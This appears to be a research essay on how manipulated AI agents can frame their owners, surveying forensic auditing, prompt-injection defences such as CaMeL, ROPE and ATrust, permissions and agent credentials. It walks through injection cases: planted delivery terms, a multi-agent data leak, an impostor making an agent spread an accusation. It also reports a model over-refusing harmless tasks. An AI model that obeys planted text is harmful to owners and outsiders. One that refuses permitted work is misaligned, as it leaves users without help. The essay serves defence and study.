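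All this evidence comes from simulations, and the best results require investigators to re-run an incident exactly, with the same model and settings. If an AI company hosts the model and may change it, they can only repeat the incident many times and estimate the difference. Without re-runs, Audita loses its advantage. Most incidents today leave ordinary logs at best, and on 184 such logs from an existing benchmark, a reduced version of Audita picked the right agent 41% of the time, compared with 41–51% for the judges.

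### Manipulators outside the record

Du and Chen's guarantees assume that participants influence each other only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen broke this assumption by moving 31% of the coordination between agents off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility but did not shift any of it onto innocent participants.

The manipulators who matter most for framing may not appear in the record at all. Suppose Alpha had installed Audita in its turret. The camera's classifier would send a signed message reporting a rifle, and the gun's controller would cite that message and fire. Every signature would be valid, but Beta, which fooled the classifier with a patterned bag, is not a participant and would have signed nothing. If the controller had to fire only when the classifier reported a weapon, and the classifier had to report whatever its model detected, neither broke its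 duty. Audita would report that they were involved but not culpable. It would have no deviation from which to build a certificate against Beta, and the massacre would look like an honest malfunction.

That would still help Alpha somewhat, because the record would contain no order to shoot villagers, but it would not show that anyone else had wanted them shot.

A planted web page or document causes a further problem, because Audita protects participants that keep their duties, and a manipulator often succeeds by making an agent break them. If the wholesaler had registered a duty never to deliver to an address that no employee had approved, its agent broke that duty when it ordered the cheese, and Audita would find it culpable. That finding would be accurate, since the agent did break the rule and the breach did cause the loss. But anyone who took it to mean that the wholesaler had meant to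 cheat the dairy would be blaming a framed principal.

The wholesaler could avoid this result by registering a weaker duty, such as following the delivery terms in its inbox. The agent would then have met its duty. In Du and Chen's tests, changing only the registered duties reversed the finding on culpability in 69.8% of cases, and they conclude that a verdict should always state the duties it relies on. A court would also have to ask whether those duties were adequate, because otherwise any deployer could protect itself by registering weak ones.

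Better duties can't close the gap completely either. Du and Chen prove that no auditor who sees only the record can both clear every agent that made an honest mistake and catch every agent whose wrong answer caused harm. To do both, the auditor would have to know the right answer independently, which in the turret case means knowing that the people at the market were carrying shopping.

### False claims of manipulation

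A principal's claim that its agent was manipulated deserves little weight without evidence, even if some principals have been framed. Suppose that, of every 100 principals whose agents do serious harm, five were framed and all five say so. If a third of the other 95 falsely claim to have been framed, there are about 32 false claims, and only about one claim in seven is true. Now suppose that 60% of the framed principals can produce the text that was planted to manipulate their agents, and 10% of the false claimants can fake such text. That leaves about three principals in each group, so a claim supported by text is roughly as likely to be true as false. These figures are invented, but they show that the value of such text as evidence depends heavily on how easily a guilty principal can fake it.

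A dishonest wholesaler may find it quite easy to fake such an attack. It could open a free email account, send itself the false delivery terms and let its agent read them, all without forging any log. Audita would not expose the fake if the wholesaler had written the email outside the record. Du and Chen also assume that nobody steals a participant's key, so their system cannot test a claim that a thief sent the order with the wholesaler's signature.

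A re-run can at least expose poorly faked claims of manipulation. Investigators can give the wholesaler's agent the same task with and without the suspicious document. If the agent orders the cheese either way, the document was not the cause. If it orders the cheese only after reading the document, the manipulation was real, but the wholesaler might still have written the document. With a hosted model, investigators need more than one re-run because the agent may behave differently each time.

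A re-run helps less if the agent acted on a stored memory, such as the note about not paying small suppliers. Unless the memory system records where each note came from, the re-run will show only that the note affected the agent, not whether it came from the owner or a stranger's document.

Evidence the principal does not control is therefore more useful. The email provider may know who opened the account that sent the document, and a website's host may have an earlier copy of a page that has since changed. The AI company's log may show when the planted text reached the model. If the text arrived after the agent placed the order, somebody added it later as an excuse.

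A principal's behaviour afterwards is weaker evidence. An innocent wholesaler would be wise to stop its agent, preserve its files and warn the dairy, but a frightened innocent one might delete everything, and a careful fraudster would take the same steps as a sensible innocent one. The Matplotlib operator left the agent running for six days, which looks bad, but Shambaugh still thought the operator was more likely to have been negligent than to have ordered the attack.

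Asking who gained also helps, but it can mislead. If the cheese went to a warehouse that the wholesaler's director had secretly rented, the claim of manipulation is probably false. If it went to a rival's customer, investigators should question the rival. But a manipulator who cares only about the scandal doesn't need to keep the cheese, and could send it to a warehouse that appears to belong to the wholesaler. Investigators should therefore find out who paid the rent as well as whose name is on the lease.

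## Agent designs that make framing harder

Deployers can design agents to make framing harder before anyone is hurt, whereas investigators can only start separating framed principals from guilty ones afterward. Some designs stop planted content from steering the agent. Others are meant to keep the agent from hurting outsiders even when it is fooled. Credentials make it harder to fake the signals that agents and people rely on, such as a supplier's name or a red cross.

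### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) set out the main idea behind the strongest defences against planted text in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. Once an agent has read untrusted material, that material must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can guarantee this, so they describe six restricted designs.

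| Pattern | How it works | What a manipulator can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, but the agent cannot react to what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads anything from outside | Change what goes into an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Make the model give the wrong answer about that document |
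| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text but has no tools | Corrupt the information that the reading model extracts |
| Code then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on outside data | Corrupt the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Plant instructions in material that the system keeps |

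In one example, a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to his boss. If the assistant follows a fixed plan, text hidden in the calendar cannot add a second email or change the recipient, but it can still change the schedule in the email. This is a serious weakness against framing, because a manipulator may need only one false message, sent to the right person in the principal's name.

CaMeL, a system from 2025, is the best-known version of the code-then-execute pattern. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

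1. A privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the tools, but no outside content. It writes a program in Python that carries out the request.
2. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a quarantined model without tools reads the document and extracts it.
3. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks the deployer's security policies. One policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without permission to see it.

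Suppose the wholesaler asks its agent to file the new delivery terms from its inbox. The program contains steps for finding and saving the document but none for ordering cheese, so the planted order has no effect. If the wholesaler had instead asked the agent to restock from its usual suppliers under the latest terms, the program would contain an ordering step, and the document could supply the false address. A policy could forbid this, but someone would have to think to write it.

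Outside data can also determine which of several planned steps the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. The turret is an almost pure case. Its software has one branch for people with rifles and another for people without, and the patterned bag causes it to take the wrong one. Separating instructions from data would not have saved the villagers, because the bag contains no instructions.

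A related design in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) may be more useful for the turret. It applies the approach to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model writes all its steps and branches before any model processes the screen, and a quarantined model then finds the buttons and text. A separate check examines that model's output and stops the task if it detects an attack. A turret could similarly compare its camera's readings with those of a different type of sensor, since a pattern that fools a camera might not fool a metal detector. Nobody has shown that this would work on a real gun, and the extra sensor would add its own errors.

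CaMeL's protection can fail when agents give each other work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a database agent, a coordinator and a notification agent, each running CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the data to an outside address as well. The coordinator put the summary into its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as instructions from its user and sent the data to the outside address. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, prevents this by passing instructions and data between agents separately.

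The researchers tested five models on 949 attack cases each. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. But in a separate test of professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. The two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, lost less, at 13.4 points with CaMeL. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in these tests the defense lowered its task success without making it any safer. The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 would also resist stronger attacks.

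### Letting some outside information through

An agent often needs information from strangers to do its job. AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks, includes many such cases, such as following the payment instructions in a bill. In tests on four older models, agents using CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks, which would make them useless to a wholesaler.

Two designs from the second half of 2026 try to solve this problem. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, let the agent change its plan as it goes but check the origin of the important values in each action, such as the recipient of a payment. A value normally has to appear in one of three places:

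- the user's own request
- a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named
- the user's own protected records, such as a log of past orders.

In ROPE, a language model chooses the rules for each task from trusted information alone. Ordinary software then enforces these rules, so rewording the planted text cannot change whether ROPE accepts a given value. On AgentDyn, 0.2–0.3% of attacks succeeded, and agents still completed up to 84% as many tasks as they did without a defence. With GPT-4o-mini, the completion rate fell from 46.7% to 36.7%.

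If the wholesaler required every delivery address to come from these sources, ROPE would block the cheese order, because the warehouse's address appears only in the planted document. It would also block a genuine change of address that arrived the same way. In one test with no tampering, a user asked an agent to pay an electricity bill, and ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

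The researchers also examined all 51 attacks that ROPE failed to stop in its main tests. In 23 of them, the harm was in the agent's reply to its user, such as a recommendation for a hotel the attacker wanted to promote. In 21, the agent sent harmful material through a permitted channel, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the other seven, the user had let outside content determine a sensitive value.

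The attacks through permitted channels matter most for framing. ROPE could stop the wholesaler's agent from ordering cheese for a strange address, but could not reliably stop it from falsely telling the dairy that payment was on its way. Checking where a name came from also does not establish whether an accusation against the named party is true.

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) uses a small trained model to divide what an agent reads into pieces and pass on only those the task requires. With GPT-4o on AgentDyn, this cut the attack success rate from 37.8% to 4.4%, and the agent completed more tasks. ATrust therefore seems to interfere less with the agent's tasks than ROPE does, but to let more attacks through. It also seems less able to stop framing, because false delivery terms are highly relevant to an order. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* found more generally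 that defences against planted instructions often fail when an attacker disguises false data as trusted data.

### Attackers who adapt

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) tested ten defences against an attacker who could learn from earlier attempts, and found that testing with attacks that never change often made a defence look much stronger than it was. Filters that search for suspicious text weakened the most. Designs that restrict the agent's actions or track where information came from mostly stayed effective, but several greatly reduced the number of tasks the agent completed.

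Agents were also generally easier to manipulate when the user's request let outside content determine what they should do. A wholesaler that tells its agent to "deal with the inbox" therefore takes a bigger risk than one that asks it to reorder 20 kilos of cheddar for the main warehouse. But people use agents largely to avoid spelling out such details.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used groups of cooperating AI agents to search for attacks, and found that even the most robust models remained vulnerable to the strongest groups. A deployer should therefore assume that somebody will eventually fool its agent.

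### Narrow permissions and the confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler (a program that turns source code into software) with permission to write to a protected folder that held a company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it and cannot detect the misuse.

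The wholesaler's agent is a confused deputy too, because it can order cheese on the wholesaler's credit and the stranger cannot. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) discusses such failures in software for building agents. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, suggests viewing a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". If deployers cannot rule out the confusion, they can at least limit what a confused agent can do.

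*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that authority should shrink each time somebody delegates it, so that an agent can do only what every delegation in the chain allows. Suppose a purchasing manager may spend €10,000 with any supplier. She lets a planning agent spend €5,000 with known suppliers, and the planning agent lets an ordering agent buy only cheese, and only until Friday. The ordering agent then cannot buy a lorry, even if someone sends it a persuasive email asking for one.

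Permissions can also depend on what the agent has already done. In Tallam's example, an agent that has read confidential material loses permission to send messages outside the company. The wholesaler could similarly suspend credit orders after its agent opens a document from an unknown sender.

Tallam tested a partial implementation and confirmed that it calculated permissions correctly and quickly. Tallam argues for the wider safety properties but has not formally proved them or tested the full system on a live agent. Narrow permissions also have a limit, because an agent needs some authority to be useful. For example, a €4,000 cheese order from a known dairy would be within the ordering agent's permissions even if a stranger had caused it.

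A turret is built to shoot, so its owner cannot take away its permission to fire. But the owner could forbid it to fire towards the road from the market while villagers are walking home. This would have prevented the massacre, but it would also give the enemy a safe way to approach the perimeter, so the guards would have to watch that road themselves.

### Protecting outsiders from a fooled agent

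A dairy that never agreed to take orders from an AI agent still bears the loss if someone fools the agent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats expected harm as the product of four things: the probability of failure, the exposure, the agent's authority to act and how far the error spreads. It gives the example of an agent that places forty orders before anyone looks. If each order costs a supplier €1,000, letting the agent place only one order until a human has checked it reduces the loss from €40,000 to €1,000, even if the agent is just as easy to fool.

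Outsiders could also help catch the error. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) found 30 artifacts in its collection that clearly showed effects on third parties, but these people rarely received a notice, a reference number for the agent's action or a way to challenge it. If the wholesaler gave every supplier a phone number for a human buyer, the dairy could ask about the strange address before it loaded the lorry. The number would have to reach the dairy separately from the order, since a manipulated agent might supply a false one.

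Tallam lists six things a system can do besides allow or block an action: pause it, pass the decision to a human, narrow the agent's permissions, change the action, defer it until some condition is met, or roll it back afterwards. The wholesaler could defer any order for a new address until the next morning, which would give its staff time to notice but would make deliveries late. A turret cannot roll back a bullet. It can pause before it fires, but a pause of ten seconds may be long enough for a real attacker to kill a guard.

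Human confirmation works only if the human pays attention. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. A deployer should therefore reserve confirmation for a few actions that could badly hurt outsiders, such as sending goods on credit to a new address or emailing an accusation to an entire contact list. Requiring confirmation for the second of these would have held Ash's message about Haman Harasha for review. The person confirming should also see the original order or camera image, because a manipulated agent may write a misleading summary.

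Permissions and confirmations still let the principal decide what the agent may do to others. Legal scholars who write about law-following AI argue that agents should have some duties that their principals cannot waive. Such an agent would refuse to commit certain crimes no matter who ordered them. The proposal is usually meant to stop people from using agents as obedient accomplices, but it could also make it harder to frame a principal.

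An agent with duties that its owner cannot override does not always have to work out who is giving the orders. Natalie got Ash to send the accusation by posing as its owner, Chris. If Ash had had a duty never to spread unsupported accusations against named people, the trick would have failed, because Ash would have refused the same order from Chris.

The agent still has to get its facts right. A turret with an absolute duty to spare civilians would have shot the villagers anyway, because it thought they had rifles. A duty to have a human look first would protect them better. Duties also have drawbacks for honest principals. Laws are often unclear, and an agent that refused to accuse anyone might fail to pass on a genuine warning about a dangerous person. So far, the case for these duties as a defence against framing rests on argument, without measurements of how many victims they would save.

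### When an emergency may be staged

A duty to protect people can itself give the manipulator a way in. Suppose the wholesaler's agent receives an urgent notice that the dairy's cheese contains listeria. The notice may be a rival's forgery. Let *p* be the probability that it is genuine. The agent has three options, with invented costs that include losses to outsiders:

- **Ignore the notice.** This causes €200,000 of harm if the notice is genuine, so the expected loss is 200,000*p*.
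- **Cancel the dairy's orders and destroy its cheese.** This wastes €20,000 if the notice is fake, so the expected loss is 20,000(1 − *p*).
- **Hold the cheese for two hours while an employee calls the food-safety agency.** The delay always costs €500, and another €4,000 if the notice is genuine, because some of the cheese is already in shops. The expected loss is 500 + 4,000*p*, assuming that the call settles the question.

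| Chance that the notice is genuine | Ignore | Cancel and destroy | Hold and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | €200 | €19,980 | €504 |
| 5% | €10,000 | €19,000 | €700 |
| 50% | €100,000 | €10,000 | €2,500 |
| 90% | €180,000 | €2,000 | €4,100 |

If the agent could only ignore the notice or cancel, it should cancel whenever *p* is above 1/11 (about 9%). If it can also hold and check, doing so is the best choice for any *p* between about 0.3% and 81%. The agent therefore doesn't need a good estimate of whether someone has staged the emergency, as long as it can protect people while a human checks, using a step that is reversible and causes little disruption.

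An agent that is too suspicious can cause large losses. If it acted only on notices that were more likely genuine than fake, it would ignore every notice with a 5% chance of being real. Over 100 such notices, the expected loss would be €1 million, mostly borne by people who ate the cheese, compared with €70,000 for holding and checking each time.

Excessive caution occurs in practice too. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 97 harmless tasks with no attack present, it refused 52. They suspect it recognised features of a well-known security test, so it might refuse far less in ordinary work.

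A manipulator can also exploit the calculation by sending more fakes. If five genuine notices arrive each year, about 2,000 forged ones would bring *p* below the level at which checking is worthwhile. The wholesaler would then save money by ignoring every notice, including the five real ones. Making the agent more or less suspicious cannot solve this problem, but a reliable way to recognise genuine notices could.

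The calculation applies less well to the turret. The law requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, so the turret's owner cannot lawfully shoot probable civilians just because doing so would lower the expected losses. The turret also might not have two hours, or even two seconds, before it has to act. It could still sound an alarm and shine a light on the people approaching while a guard looked at them. If they were real attackers, this caution would put the guards in more danger.

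### Credentials for agents

An agent could check a cryptographic signature to find out whether a notice came from the food-safety agency. The same technique can tell outsiders whose agent they are dealing with. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose an identity for AI agents with four parts:

1. a digital fingerprint of the model
2. a profile of its usual behaviour
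3. a cryptographic key that proves the agent's identity
4. a time-limited delegation that ties its actions to a responsible human.

These credentials could have exposed the impostor who fooled Ash by changing his display name.

 

The delegation would help the dairy most if it also stated what the agent was allowed to do. If it covered only deliveries to the wholesaler's own warehouses, the dairy could see that the cheese order exceeded the agent's authority and refuse to ship. The wholesaler's agent could also reject new delivery terms that weren't signed by a known business partner.

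Credentials do not help when a manipulator fools the genuine agent. The order would carry the wholesaler's valid signature, which, like a signed record, would prove whose agent acted but not why. Ramil and colleagues want, among other things, to prevent owners from denying responsibility for their agents. A system that succeeds at this also makes a framed owner harder to believe. The model's fingerprint would not reveal the manipulation either, because a planted document or a patterned bag leaves the model unchanged.

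Ramil and colleagues' proofs for their framework depend on stated assumptions, including that the cryptography is secure. In practice, firms would also have to protect their keys and cancel stolen ones quickly. A small dairy without the right software might be unable to check orders or to trade with firms that require credentials.

### The Red Cross's digital emblem

Anyone can copy the red cross, just as they can copy a supplier's name. The ICRC has therefore started work on an Authenticated Digital Emblem (ADEM), which lets protected organisations mark their digital systems with a sign backed by cryptographic certificates. Someone who copied a hospital's website could reproduce the red cross on it but could not create a valid certificate.

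In a Lieber Institute post, Kwik and Wiese recommend ADEM as a remedy for cyber-defence agents that learn to pose as the ICRC. They consider such agents extremely unlikely to fake a certificate-based sign. They mention that ADEM was recently tested at an exercise run by CCDCOE but give no results, so the test is evidence that the project has moved beyond a proposal, but not that the emblem reduces attacks on protected systems.

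A valid emblem would prove only that somebody with the right key had marked the system. It could not prove that a hospital's server held no military data or that nobody had stolen the key, and it could not force an enemy to respect the mark.

A missing emblem would prove even less, since a real hospital may have lost its connection or never registered. Armies would therefore have to program their agents to spare anything with a valid emblem without treating everything else as a target. Otherwise the emblem would worsen the compliance paradox, in which fakes lead armies to demand more proof from people who deserve protection.

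ADEM would not help the villagers with the patterned bags, who have no digital system to mark. It could help with the fake humanitarian convoy if the defenders' surveillance system required authenticated signals before classifying vehicles as medical. The enemy would then need a stolen key, because copying a code would no longer work.

### Testing for framing

None of the tests discussed here measures framing directly. The benchmarks for CaMeL, ROPE and ATrust record whether the agent completed its user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's, but not what outsiders lost or whom they blamed. An attack that steals the wholesaler's money therefore counts the same as one that cheats a dairy in the wholesaler's name. *Who Owns This Agent?* is more relevant to framing because it sorts harm by whether the agent's operator was benign or malicious, but it does not test whether observers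 can tell the two apart.

The closest study is by Shapira and colleagues, who let people manipulate agents that had real owners and could contact others. They observed that people tended to hold the owner responsible, even though the agents often followed someone else's wishes. But these were case studies, so they cannot show how much any design reduces the danger.

Researchers could test a defence directly by running the cheese fraud many times against the same agent, with and without the defence. They would count the dairy's losses, then show mock jurors the evidence the dairy would have and ask whom they blamed. Both measurements are necessary because a defence could improve one and worsen the other. Credentials, for example, might prevent most forged orders but make the wholesaler look guiltier whenever a stranger fooled its real agent.
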